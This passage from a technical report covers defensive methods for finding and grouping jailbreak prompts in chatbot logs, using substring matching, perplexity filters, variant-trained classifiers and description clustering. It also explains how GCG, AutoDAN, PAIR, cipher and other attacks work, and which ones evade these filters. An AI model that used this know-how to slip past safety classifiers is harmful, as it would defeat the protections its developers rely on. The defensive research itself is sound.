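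If the developer doesn't yet have a suffix to test for containment, the software can search for shared substrings. It records every run of, say, 50 characters in every flagged prompt and links any two prompts that have a run in common. A 180-character prompt has 131 such runs, so a million of these prompts produce 131 million entries, far fewer than the half a trillion pairs of prompts. Two prompts with the same 100-character suffix share 51 runs. The software can then recover the suffix by extending the match in both directions until the prompts differ.

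Harmless prompts also share long runs, because people paste the same email footers, software licences and exam questions into chatbots. The software should therefore ignore runs that are common in ordinary traffic. Small edits can also break exact runs. Changing two characters, one about a third of the way in from each end of the suffix, would break every run of 50. But it would alter only ten of the suffix's 96 five-grams, so the containment of the original in the edited prompt would still be 0.90. A developer could use shared runs to discover a suffix and containment to find edited copies of it.

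### A new suffix for each request

An attacker with enough computing power can find a separate suffix for every request. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, generated 1,407 GCG prompts in 50 hours on one graphics processor, or about one every two minutes. A language model trained to write the suffixes is faster still. *AmpleGCG* (2024) introduced such a model, which was trained on many pairs of requests and working suffixes, according to its successor, *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024). The model generates a wide range of gibberish suffixes fitted to whatever request the attacker enters.

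Two suffixes produced in these ways may share no run of characters, in which case neither substring matching nor containment can connect them. But GCG changes one token at a time, so candidates from neighbouring steps of one search are near-duplicates, and an attacker might send several of them. If a five-letter token is replaced in a 180-character prompt, the two versions share 167 of their 185 distinct five-grams, a similarity of 0.90. A model that writes suffixes may also reuse certain fragments, as an attacker model may reuse certain openings, but nobody seems to have published a near-duplicate rate for its output.

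Matching on the request works better because GCG leaves it in plain words. Alon and Kamfonas's 1,407 prompts came from 67 requests, with about 20 suffixes for each. Two prompts with the same 80-character request and different 100-character suffixes have a Jaccard similarity of 80/280, or 0.29, but they share 31 substrings of 50 characters. Substring matching would therefore sort the prompts into roughly 67 groups by goal. It would not show that one person had sent them all, and it would fail if an attacker reworded the request each time, because the prompts would share no long substrings.

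A suffix made for one request may also work on others. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, optimised 1,200 suffixes for a small open model, each on a single request, and tried them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. Universal and single-purpose suffixes therefore differ in degree. An attacker has a reason to reuse a strong suffix, and a developer who finds one in the log should search for it in other prompts, even if it seems to fit only one request.

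### Measuring unreadability

Even when two suffixes share no text, both look wrong, and perplexity gives this a number. A language model reads a text from left to right and assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it. For a text of t tokens, the perplexity is

PPL = exp[−(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)],

where the sum runs over the tokens. If every token had a probability of one in 50, the perplexity would be 50. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives a harmless example, scored by the older model GPT-2. "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137 and "This film is bad" has 237, but a single typing error, "This film is goodd", raises the score to 1,045.

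GCG prompts usually have far higher perplexity than plain requests. In *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (2025), plain harmful requests ranged from about 6 to 320, while most GCG prompts exceeded 6,000. Alon and Kamfonas, using GPT-2, found that nearly 90% of their GCG prompts scored above 1,000. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that perplexities from different models are not comparable, so a threshold set for one scoring model doesn't carry over to another.

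Perplexity is an average, so a long readable passage can hide a short unreadable one. If 400 tokens of ordinary prose have a perplexity of 20 and a 20-token suffix has a perplexity of 6,000, the whole prompt scores 26. A windowed filter solves this by scoring short stretches separately and using the highest score. In this example, a ten-token window inside the suffix would score about 6,000.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both kinds of filter. They set each threshold at the highest score of any plain harmful request so that the filters would react only to the suffixes. Alon and Kamfonas instead trained a classifier on both perplexity and prompt length. Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *LatentBreak*, moved a ten-token window along the prompt one token at a time and chose a threshold that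 wrongly flagged 0.5% of 600 harmless prompts. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports on a filter for emails containing unreadable strings produced by a different search method.

| Filter | Unreadable attacks caught | Harmless texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, whole prompt | 99% to 100% | 6.3% |
| Jain and colleagues, windows | 100% | 8.9% |
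| Alon and Kamfonas, perplexity and length | 98.9% | About 1 in 26,000 |
| Mura and colleagues, sliding window | All successful GCG prompts, on 13 models | 0.5% |
| *Lessons from Defending Gemini*, emails | 68% to 90% | 0% to 1% |

The false positive rates differ much more than the detection rates. Jain and colleagues averaged theirs over five scoring models, and the individual rates for the windowed filter ranged from 2.5% to 16%. The figure of one in 26,000 follows from the accuracy scores Alon and Kamfonas report for their test set, which they drew from the same collections of ordinary prompts as their training data. Mura and colleagues' 0.5% is just three prompts out of 600. A developer would need to measure the rate on its own traffic.

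### What else the filters flag

Alon and Kamfonas found that the causes of high scores in ordinary prompts included programming code, mathematics, irregular symbols, misspelled English and words in other languages, especially when the prompts were very short. Some harmless prompts scored ten times as high as the GCG prompts. Adding length to the classifier helped because a GCG prompt contains a full request plus a suffix, whereas many of the highest-scoring harmless prompts were only a few words long. Length would be less useful for recognising a harmless prompt in which a programmer has pasted a long block of encoded data.

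The filter makes errors on rare languages partly because of its scoring model. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written text, found that GPT-2 gives weaker and less stable probability estimates outside English. The filter may therefore mistake an ordinary question in Zulu for gibberish. A scoring model trained on more languages should make fewer of these mistakes, but rare languages have little text to train on, which weakens scoring models as well as translation systems.

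Unreadable text can also have low perplexity. Some of Alon and Kamfonas's prompts still ended in the row of repeated punctuation marks that the search starts from, and these had a perplexity below 18 because repetition is easy to predict. Morse code might also escape a perplexity filter because it uses few symbols.

Jain and colleagues concluded that a developer could not simply reject every prompt these filters flag, though the flags might help identify malicious users as part of a wider effort. A filter that flags 6.3% of harmless prompts would flag 63,000 in every million. Perplexity may separate attacks from harmless prompts better on some real traffic. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) compared 128 strings from a GCG-based method with real user queries from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and found that perplexity separated them almost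 perfectly.

### One bin for every unreadable prompt

Even a filter with no false positives would not group attacks, because it gives each prompt a single score that doesn't identify the attack. Two unrelated suffixes can both score 6,000, and one universal suffix gets different scores after different requests. Alon and Kamfonas suggested trying their classifier on ciphers and Base64 as well. That might improve detection, but it would put GCG suffixes, encoded requests and stray blocks of code in one group, which shouldn't be treated as a single attack family.

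The bin is still a useful place to start because it is much smaller than the whole log, so the developer can examine it more closely. Software can first try the decoders and language detectors described in earlier sections. Prompts that decode into readable text, or that turn out to be in Zulu or Python, go back to the usual methods of comparison. Most of what remains should be optimised strings, typing errors and random characters.

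A perplexity filter can help group prompts with gibberish suffixes if it shows where the unexpected text is. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* describes a detector that judges each token, so the software can cut out the odd stretch and compare it separately. Two copies of a universal suffix would then score close to 1, even if the full prompts had a similarity of only 0.38. If one cut missed ten of the suffix's 100 characters, the score would still be about 0.9. The remaining readable text is the request, which the developer can group by goal using embeddings. If both the suffixes and the requests differ, the prompts share only the technique, which isn't enough to tell whether they came from one attacker or 50.

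### Optimised prompts that read normally

Attackers can also optimise for readability. Jain and colleagues changed GCG to favour low perplexity as well as compliance, but by the time 20% of the prompts passed the windowed filter, they worked about as often as requests with no suffix. Other search methods have done better, such as *AutoDAN* (2023), which evolves readable prompts from handwritten jailbreaks. In the comparison where most GCG prompts had perplexities above 6,000, AutoDAN's ranged from 12 to 270, within the range for plain requests.

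A windowed filter can still catch these prompts. Mura and colleagues' filter stopped every successful AutoDAN prompt on all 13 models, including Mistral 7B, where 94.3% of the attacks had worked without it. Length may be part of the reason, since AutoDAN's prompts were about 37 to 77 times as long as the plain requests, and a longer text has more windows in which one odd phrase can raise the maximum. For the same reason, a threshold set on short harmless prompts may flag too many long ones.

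Results against other fluent attacks are mixed. On the open model Qwen 7B, Mura and colleagues' filter cut TAP's success rate from 69.8% to 20.1% and PAIR's from 56.6% to 18.9%, so roughly three in ten of the working prompts still got through. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a perplexity filter on 3,000 records of readable jailbreak attempts, 346 of them successful, and the filter flagged none of them at any of five thresholds. A developer who relied on unreadability to recognise optimised prompts could miss many of them once attackers changed their search method.

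Fluent prompts may be easier for a reviewer to group than gibberish. AutoDAN starts from handwritten scripts, so some of their wording may survive in the results and link them to a known family. Another 2023 paper, also titled *AutoDAN*, describes a separate method that builds readable prompts without a starting script. Although its search rewarded only compliance and readability, many of the prompts used techniques familiar from handwritten jailbreaks, such as setting the request in a fictional scene or asking for the answer in another language. A reviewer could group these prompts by technique, even if no two shared a phrase.

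## Recognising an attack method from one example

When a flagged prompt has no near-duplicates in the log, a developer can have a language model write some and train a classifier on them. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works with a benchmark called RapidResponseBench. The benchmark gave a defence one or more successful prompts from each of six attack methods and measured how many new attacks still succeeded. It also included altered versions of each method, to imitate an attacker who changes tactics after a fix.

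| Method | How it makes prompts | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | An attacker model writes and revises each one | Misspelt or translated words and stray characters |
| ReNeLLM | Puts the request inside an unfinished table or program | Puts it inside an unfinished paragraph |
| Skeleton Key | Adds a standard instruction to warn instead of refusing | Adds a second instruction |
| Many-shot | Fills a long prompt with examples of harmful answers | Uses more examples |
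| Crescendo | Leads a conversation to the topic in small steps | Encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | Encodes the request in Caesar or ASCII | Uses Morse |

Peng and colleagues ran the attacks on three non-overlapping sets of 100 harmful requests. They used the first set for the prompts the defender had observed, the second to test the same methods on new requests, and the third to test the altered methods. The targets were GPT-4o and two small open models, each protected by Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier that reads the prompt first.

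Llama 3.1 70B then wrote 1,000 variants for each method. It received one observed prompt and a new harmful request, summarised the trick in the prompt, and applied it to the new request. Given the ship's-baker prompt about sourdough, such a model might note that a character gives the chatbot a reason to discuss bread, and write similar scenes about croissants, rye and pizza dough. The variants apply the same technique to different goals, whereas TAP rewords its attempts at a single request.

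Five defences used the variants. In the first, a language model wrote regular expressions, which are patterns that match particular strings of characters, and the system blocked any prompt that matched one. The second trained a simple classifier on the prompts' embeddings. The third fine-tuned Llama Guard 2, which took more compute. The fourth showed Llama Guard the five most similar known jailbreaks before it judged a prompt, and the fifth added a safety reminder to the end of the prompt.

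### How much one example achieved

After seeing one example of each attack method, the fine-tuned classifier cut the attack success rate by 99.6% for those methods and by 93.6% for altered versions of them.

Regular expressions also reduced the success of the same methods more than fifteenfold after one example, but they lost much more of their effect on the altered versions. The classifier trained on embeddings was also less effective on those versions. All five defences stopped some altered attacks, and they generally worked better with more examples.

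Much of the fine-tuned classifier's success came from training on machine-written variants. Without them, attacks succeeded 12% of the time across both test sets, compared with about 1.3% when it trained on 1,000 variants per method. For the test without variants, the researchers repeated the observed prompts to keep the training set the same size, so the improvement came from variety and not from extra training. A single example per method still helped. The published figures imply that the altered attacks originally succeeded about 40% of the time. If the unaltered ones did about as well, training on one repeated example per method stopped roughly two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

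With regular expressions and the embedding classifier, the variants only about halved the attack success rate. Using a stronger model to write the variants also helped the fine-tuned classifier. The remaining attack success rate was about 40% lower with variants from the strongest model than with variants from the weakest.

Peng and colleagues set the fine-tuned classifier's threshold to keep refusals of harmless prompts at their previous level, and these refusals rose very little in the test. But the harmless prompts for training and testing came from the same collection, WildChat, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have helped keep the increase small. A developer whose users ask different kinds of questions could see more of these refusals.

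### What the classifier recognises

The averages probably make one-off prompts look easier to recognise than they are. Skeleton Key and many-shot prompts reuse a lot of text, and a prompt in ASCII is an obvious string of numbers. The regular-expression results suggest that wording or format alone is enough to catch most of the unaltered attacks in the benchmark. PAIR and Crescendo write new text each time, so they are closer to the one-off prompts a defender faces.

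The classifier could also fail seriously on one altered method despite an average reduction of 93.6% in attack success across them. If all six methods had been equally successful at first and the classifier now stopped five of them completely, the sixth could still succeed 38% as often as before.

The classifier may block Morse only because it has learned to reject unreadable text in general. Morse, Caesar and ASCII all look unlike ordinary WildChat prompts. Rejecting unreadable text would block the attack but, like a perplexity filter, would not help to group it.

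Peng and colleagues did not cluster prompts. They assumed that the defence could not tell the methods apart, so they gave the model that wrote the variants only one observed prompt at a time, and trained the classifier on all the variants as jailbreaks without labelling the method. The classifier learned features that prompts made with the same method share, but its output doesn't show which method a prompt belongs to.

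A developer could probably use the same procedure to group jailbreaks by training a separate classifier on the variants of each one-off prompt. If the classifier for prompt A flags prompt B but few other jailbreaks, A and B are likely to share a technique. Training would take 250 hours on one machine for 500 one-off prompts at half an hour each. Small classifiers on embeddings would train much faster, although they did worse on altered attacks. Peng and colleagues did not try grouping prompts this way, so it is uncertain how well the groups would match the real methods.

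The groups would also depend on the quality of the variants, and some in the experiment were poor. One cipher variant decoded into a muddled question that only loosely resembled the intended hacking request. A Skeleton Key variant that should have asked for a weapon instead asked for a household device to warn neighbours of an emergency. A prompt like that still illustrates the technique, but it is unsuitable for grouping attacks by goal.

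### Searching a store of known attacks

A searchable store of known attacks can show which earlier prompts a new one matches, which a yes-or-no classifier doesn't do. In *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether embeddings could find prompts made by the same method. They added a few examples of one method to a store of up to 50,000 other harmful prompts, embedded new prompts made by that method, and checked whether the four closest entries were also made by it.

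For ReNeLLM and Skeleton Key, nearly all of the closest entries used the same method once the store contained 8 to 16 examples of it. Accuracy was lower for requests translated into Marathi, which the researchers attribute to prompts in other languages already in the store. This is good evidence that embeddings can group some jailbreaks by technique, even in a store full of prompts with other goals. However, the two methods that did best both rely on prepared instructions or scenarios, so near-duplicate software might have found some of the same matches. The researchers did not run this test on PAIR.

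They also used the store as a defence by placing the closest harmful prompts, with suitable refusals, before each new prompt. With 100 examples of each method in the store, ReNeLLM's average success rate on three small open models fell from 58% to 10%, and Skeleton Key's from 53% to 20%. Skeleton Key still succeeded that often even though the search almost always found other examples of it, so recognising a method does not guarantee that the model will refuse it.

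PAIR's success rate fell from 33% to 16%, although the researchers had filled the store with plain harmful requests, not PAIR prompts. The search may have matched prompts by goal, finding stored requests for similar things.

Galinkin and Sablotny compared this kind of lookup with classifiers trained on embeddings. Their lookup gave each new prompt the label of its closest match in a store of known jailbreaks and harmless prompts. The table shows the results on prompts held out of training.

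| Detector | Embedding model | F1 | Harmless prompts flagged | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Snowflake | 0.833 | 0.9% | 21.9% |
| Neural network | NV-Embed | 0.824 | 2.4% | 13.1% |
| Closest match | NV-Embed | 0.793 | 3.1% | 12.0% |

A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, had the highest F1 score and far fewer false positives than the closest-match method, but it missed almost twice as many jailbreaks. Part of the difference may come from the embeddings, because the two methods used different embedding models. When both used NV-Embed, their error rates were much closer. The forest's lower false positive rate is a good reason to prefer it for blocking, but a reviewer trying to group prompts might prefer the closest-match method.

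The forest did much worse on unfamiliar data. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, it missed 81% of the jailbreaks. It scored an F1 of 0.96 on JailbreakHub, but that collection came from Shen and colleagues, who also supplied most of the training data. The training data included only 126 prompts generated with AutoDAN and TAP, so none of these scores is good evidence of how well the forest detects machine-written attacks.

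### Variants in production

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test of variant generation on about 16,000 prompts written by human testers who had attacked the company's classifiers. Anthropic split the prompts by date, generated variants of the earlier half, and trained a classifier on those variants. The success rate of the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%.

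The experiment is more realistic than RapidResponseBench because the later prompts were whatever the testers thought of next. But the earlier half contained about 8,000 prompts, so the result doesn't show what a developer can do with a single example. The same testers may also have reused their favourite techniques in both halves.

Training the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, although deployment could add days. The false positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic expected more examples of harmless advanced biology to lower the rate.

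Harmless examples are important in a system that the Chinese security company Sangfor has used since April 2026. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which starts with a written description of a new technique and at least 30 examples. A language model works out rules for rewriting text in the same style and applies them to ordinary requests, both harmful and harmless. This produces about 4,000 new prompts, half of them harmless. The system then keeps every prompt that the current classifier misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, and only some of the rest.

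The harmless half of the training examples keeps the classifier from treating the style itself as dangerous. Sangfor's original classifier caught 97% of harmful role-play prompts but also flagged 67% of harmless ones. After an update aimed at role-play, it caught 98% and flagged only 1.7%. The update made the classifier much better at blocking attacks without blocking harmless prompts, but no better at grouping attacks by technique, because the training teaches it that a harmless prompt can use the same style as a jailbreak.

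Ming and colleagues tested each update on customers' prompts and on a published attack of the same kind that they had not used in training. The table gives each technique's F1 scores just before and after the update.

| Technique | Customers' prompts: before | After | Published attack: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in classical Chinese | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Role-play | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
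| Mathematical notation | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.92 |

The improvement on published attacks suggests that the classifier learned more than the wording of Sangfor's own examples. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when the company's security team did it by hand. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats, which included both new techniques and new harmful subjects.

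The one failure was on an attack in a low-resource language. The models that write the variants are weak in such languages, so the training data was poor. A developer who can't translate a prompt well enough to group it may also have trouble generating variants of it.

### Finding the first example

Someone has to notice an attack before a model can write variants of it. Peng and colleagues assumed that a developer could identify harmful answers after sending them, but not quickly enough to block them. A check made after sending can be slower and more accurate, or a person can read the answer. Outsiders can also find attacks, and Anthropic invites security researchers to report cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 through the bug-reporting platform HackerOne.

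A fix made after an attack first succeeds is most useful when one success does little damage. Anthropic argued in a 2025 report that the weapons projects it was most concerned about would require dozens of queries over weeks or months, which would leave time to respond. If a single answer were enough to cause serious harm, even retraining a classifier within an hour would be too late to prevent it.

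Software can look for unfamiliar attacks by measuring how far a prompt is from a classifier's training data. This might catch attacks that a classifier otherwise misses. In *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard caught 72% of plain harmful prompts but only 12% of the same prompts in Base64. The paper's own classifier flags prompts that are far from its training data and then updates itself on them. It reached its best performance against a new attack after a median of two updates.

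Distance from the training data is less useful for detecting attacks that look ordinary. When Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on their six threats, it flagged none of the prompts for two kinds of misinformation written in plain language, and only 20% to 60% of the prompts for the other four. A PAIR prompt that reads like a normal story could be missed in the same way.

Sangfor searches for new harmful subjects by averaging the embedding distance from each conversation to its ten closest training examples, much like the stateful image detector. The software then clusters the conversations that score above the 99th percentile for the training data and alerts a reviewer when a cluster reaches 30 members. A single PAIR prompt would therefore go unnoticed unless at least 29 other unusual conversations were clustered with it. Sangfor considers automatic detection too unreliable for new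 techniques and relies on customers, internal testers, research papers and security forums to find them.

Developers can also create the first example themselves. In December 2025, OpenAI described a rapid response loop for the agent in its Atlas web browser. Automated testers looked for new prompt injections, and the company retrained the agent to resist them. *DARWIN* (2026) describes a safety classifier trained on prompts from an attacker model that keeps developing new strategies. The classifier caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe prompts on nine benchmarks. With either approach, developers don't have to wait for a real attack, but the automated attacker may miss a technique that a person would think of.

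### Attackers who respond to the fix

The altered methods in RapidResponseBench were fixed in advance, so no attacker revised a prompt after the new classifier blocked it. A live PAIR search would make such revisions automatically. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who knew how the defence worked might design new methods around it. Piet and colleagues found that even without such attackers, a fixed classifier eventually stops working as jailbreaks change, so a developer would have to keep collecting examples and retraining.

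Attackers can also interfere with the retraining. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that doctored examples can badly corrupt the new classifier even when they make up only 1% of the training data. Sangfor requires a person to confirm each new threat before its system generates variants, partly to make such tampering harder.

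## Grouping by a written description of goal or technique

A developer can have a language model describe each conversation in a sentence or two, then group the descriptions instead of the prompts. In the earlier PAIR example, the prompts about the ship's baker and the monks' loaves shared no five-grams. But a model asked what each user wants would probably write something like "The user wants instructions for making bread" for both. It should write the same for a bread question in Base64 or Zulu if it can read the encoding or language, so the developer doesn't need a separate tool for each disguise.

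### How Clio works

Anthropic's Clio system uses this idea (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). An analyst starts with a sample of conversations and one or more questions to answer about each. Each answer is called a "facet". A program can compute simple facets, such as the number of turns. For the others, a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, reads the conversation and answers in at most two English sentences, without proper nouns. One standard question is what the user's overall request is.

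An embedding model turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers, and k-means groups the lists. Anthropic adjusts k to the size of the sample but keeps the values secret, because they would help an attacker work out how many coordinated conversations could go unnoticed.

A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then names each cluster. It reads 50 randomly chosen answers from the cluster and the 50 closest answers from outside it, so that the name fits this cluster and not its neighbours. For example, "Request baking instructions" would be too broad a name for a cluster about bread if a neighbouring cluster were about cakes.

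A large sample can produce thousands of clusters, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. The software embeds the names and descriptions of the clusters and divides them into neighbourhoods of about 40. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, merges the duplicates, assigns every cluster to a category and renames the categories to fit their contents. The software repeats this for each level. With L levels, the target number of clusters shrinks at each step by the factor

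(n_top/n_base)^(1/(L − 1)),

where n_base and n_top are the numbers at the bottom and the top. Going from 1,000 clusters to 10 in three levels gives (10/1,000)^(1/2), or 0.1, so the middle level has 100. The analyst can browse the result as a tree or a map, and colour it by another facet, such as language.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, assuming an average of 1,000 tokens each. Of that, $45 is for using Haiku to read and describe the conversations. At the prices they list, using Sonnet for that step would cost about $540.

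### How accurate the groups are

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages, on subjects from 20 known categories. Clio grouped the conversations without seeing the categories, then matched each cluster to the category that fit best. It put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful or unethical subjects, in 18 categories. Some of those categories overlapped, and the researchers also suspect that Claude was evasive both when it wrote the conversations and when it described them.

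Grouping jailbreaks is harder than either test. Claude wrote the conversations, so the describing model could probably read their languages, and the procedure for writing them did not include ciphers or other disguises. The 15 languages did not include Zulu, Hmong or Scots Gaelic. The categories were also broad, such as financial planning or religious questions, so a system could score well without distinguishing one scam from another.

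A check on real conversations is more encouraging. People read 200 of them, half of which Anthropic's safety tools had flagged, and judged the description accurate for 98% of the flagged ones and 93% of the others. In long conversations on several subjects, the description sometimes left out requests, but it usually kept the more harmful ones. The reviewers also examined 5,904 assignments to clusters and found that, on average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

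### Finding coordinated accounts

Clio produced a large cluster of conversations from many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a safety classifier applied to each one separately would have had no grounds to flag it. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were automated and working together to produce spam, and removed them. Another cluster led to a network of accounts that used an identical, complex prompt structure for sexually explicit role-play. Near-duplicate detection software might have found that network too, but Tamkin and colleagues report that several of their cases used formats that would have evaded simple text matching.

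Descriptions can also connect prompts that a classifier flagged with similar ones that it missed. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was from 1 to 5, then compared the average rating in each cluster with the share that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. But in one cluster of role-play on sensitive themes, the classifiers had flagged only 31% of the conversations, so a developer who grouped only flagged prompts would have missed the rest. The classifiers also often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

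Because a cluster can include innocent users, Anthropic did not ban accounts automatically on the basis of Clio's results.

### Attacks too rare to form a cluster

When Anthropic uses Clio for research, Clio protects privacy by discarding clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example. Clio would discard a cluster of 500 jailbreak attempts from one account. With a 50-conversation minimum, it would also discard a cluster of 30 conversations in which 30 different people each used the same attack once. On its customer page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, Anthropic promises that each insight it shares will represent "a meaningful diversity of users".

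Anthropic has renamed the system Anthropic Insights, and in spring 2026 it let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR design studies with it, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Each study covered about 250,000 conversations. Privacy testers could not identify any user from the results, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic said it would substantially raise the minimum number of users in future studies (*Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"*, 2026). Other AI providers run similar systems, but Annamalai and colleagues found that only Clio had enough published detail for them to test.

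Clio's safety runs do not apply these minimums, so the 500 attempts from one account would remain visible, as would the 60 translated copies of a script from the earlier example. Near-duplicate software split those copies into 12 groups of five, but Clio describes them all in English, so they could form a single cluster. A few authorised staff can trace the results of safety runs to accounts.

A one-off prompt is still easy to miss, because k-means assigns every conversation to a cluster, even one that resembles no other. If the prompt lands in a cluster with 99 harmless conversations, the naming model receives only 50 of the 100 descriptions, so there is a 50% chance that the prompt's description is left out. In a cluster of 1,000, that chance rises to 95%. Even if the description is included, the model is instructed to choose a name that reflects most of the cluster, not just one or two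 members. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

A developer could reduce this problem by describing only flagged prompts, which removes most of the harmless conversations. The developer could also link descriptions only when their similarity exceeds a threshold, so that an unusual one stays on its own and a reviewer can read it. With either option, a unique attack would still have no group, but it would be easier to notice.

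### How the question determines the groups

Suppose the developer has logged five prompts sent to the chatbot that must not discuss bread. The table shows how a model that describes prompts might answer two questions about them.

| Prompt | What does the user want to know? | How does the prompt present the request? |
|---|---|---|
| A ship's baker explains how long sourdough should rise | Rising time for sourdough | As a story |
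| A monk in a monastery kitchen explains how long sourdough should rise | Rising time for sourdough | As a story |
| A ship's baker explains how to fold croissants | Folding croissants | As a story |
| The sourdough question in a Caesar cipher | Rising time for sourdough | In code |
| The sourdough question in Swahili | Rising time for sourdough | Directly, in Swahili |

Grouping by the first answer puts the four sourdough prompts together and leaves out the croissant prompt. Grouping by the second puts the three stories together and leaves the other two prompts ungrouped. A vague question such as "What is this conversation about?" could produce either result, or a group of prompts about ships.

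The sourdough group would help someone find which accounts were after the same information. It would be a poor basis for a fix, because it mixes stories, ciphers and translations with any plain requests for the same thing. A classifier trained on it might learn to recognise sourdough and then miss a similar story about croissants. To fix the weakness to role-play, the developer needs the three stories and some harmless ones for contrast.

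Small changes in wording also matter. During the 2026 studies, Anthropic removed all the answers to one of the Oxford team's questions because it strongly suspected that poor phrasing had produced misleading clusters. The outside researchers had first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the conversations. Some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which includes less casual and creative use. A developer would do better to test a question on hand-sorted jailbreaks from its own log.

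The question should also allow the answer "none". If it assumes that the user tried to get past the safeguards, the describing model will report a trick even in ordinary conversations. In an example from Anthropic's appendix, a model asked about each user's attitude to running might answer that someone who wanted book recommendations disliked running because they preferred to sit down.

Asking Haiku about goal and technique together costs little more than asking about one of them. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that, per 100,000 conversations, reading costs $32.50 and writing the answers to one question costs $12.50. If Haiku answers both questions in one reading, the developer pays only for the extra text and can then look up which techniques people use for each goal.

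The 2026 studies produced descriptions of both goals and techniques. Anthropic shared most clusters that described what users had attempted, even when it was against the rules, but withheld those that described how users had got around its safeguards. It altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study. This is a sensible precaution, but it leaves outside researchers with much less information about techniques than about goals.

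### Having a model name the tactics

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) used written descriptions of technique. The researchers took conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public set of chatbot conversations. They kept the prompts that got a harmful answer from a model with light safety training, read about 200 of them by hand, and wrote definitions of 35 tactics.

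For each remaining prompt, GPT-4 first wrote out the plain request without the jailbreak. It then listed the prompt's tactics, including any not among the 35, with an excerpt and an explanation for each, and defined every new tactic. The researchers clustered the tactics by their definitions because GPT-4 sometimes gave very different names to the same tactic. They used the same procedure on jailbreaks from other sources, including an early version of Shen and colleagues' collection and prompts written by PAIR and TAP.

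| Source | Prompts | Tactics found | Clusters of tactics | Tactics per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chat logs | 16,854 | 105,438 | 5,688 | 6.3 |
| Jailbreaks shared online | 666 | 4,378 | 510 | 6.6 |
| PAIR | 400 | 1,854 | 162 | 4.6 |
| TAP | 398 | 1,861 | 149 | 4.7 |

The figures for PAIR and TAP are the best evidence so far that machine-written prompts have something in common even when their wording differs. PAIR's clusters of tactics contain about 11 instances each on average. The jailbreaks shared online produced more than three times as many clusters from fewer than twice as many prompts, so the attacker model appears to use a narrower range of tactics than people do. This would fit with PAIR's use of only three sets of instructions.

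A prompt with four or five tactics belongs to four or five groups, though, so the method doesn't give each prompt a single family. A developer could compare sets of tactics with the same Jaccard similarity used for five-grams. If one prompt combines a story, an expert character, a historical setting and a numbered list, and another replaces the historical setting with a disclaimer, they share three of the five tactics used between them, a similarity of 0.6. Tactics that occur in nearly every jailbreak should count for less, just as common runs of text should in a search for shared suffixes.

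The total of 5,688 clusters probably overstates the number of different tricks. The two sets of chat logs had 2,526 and 3,903 clusters when counted separately, and these add up to only 741 more than the combined total. If the counts are comparable, about one cluster in eight appeared in both sets. Some of the clusters that appeared in only one set must be rare tactics, but some may just be definitions that GPT-4 worded unusually.

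In the same paper, the researchers also embedded PAIR's successful prompts and compared them directly, without descriptions. Across six target models, the average similarity was about 0.8 for prompts written for the same request and about 0.53 for all successful prompts. Embedding the prompts themselves therefore groups PAIR's attacks partly by goal. With AutoDAN, which starts from handwritten scripts, both averages were above 0.95, so the shared script mattered far more than the request. A developer who embeds raw prompts can't control whether the request or the script dominates, but one who asks for a description of the technique can leave the goal out.

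### Choosing from a fixed list of techniques

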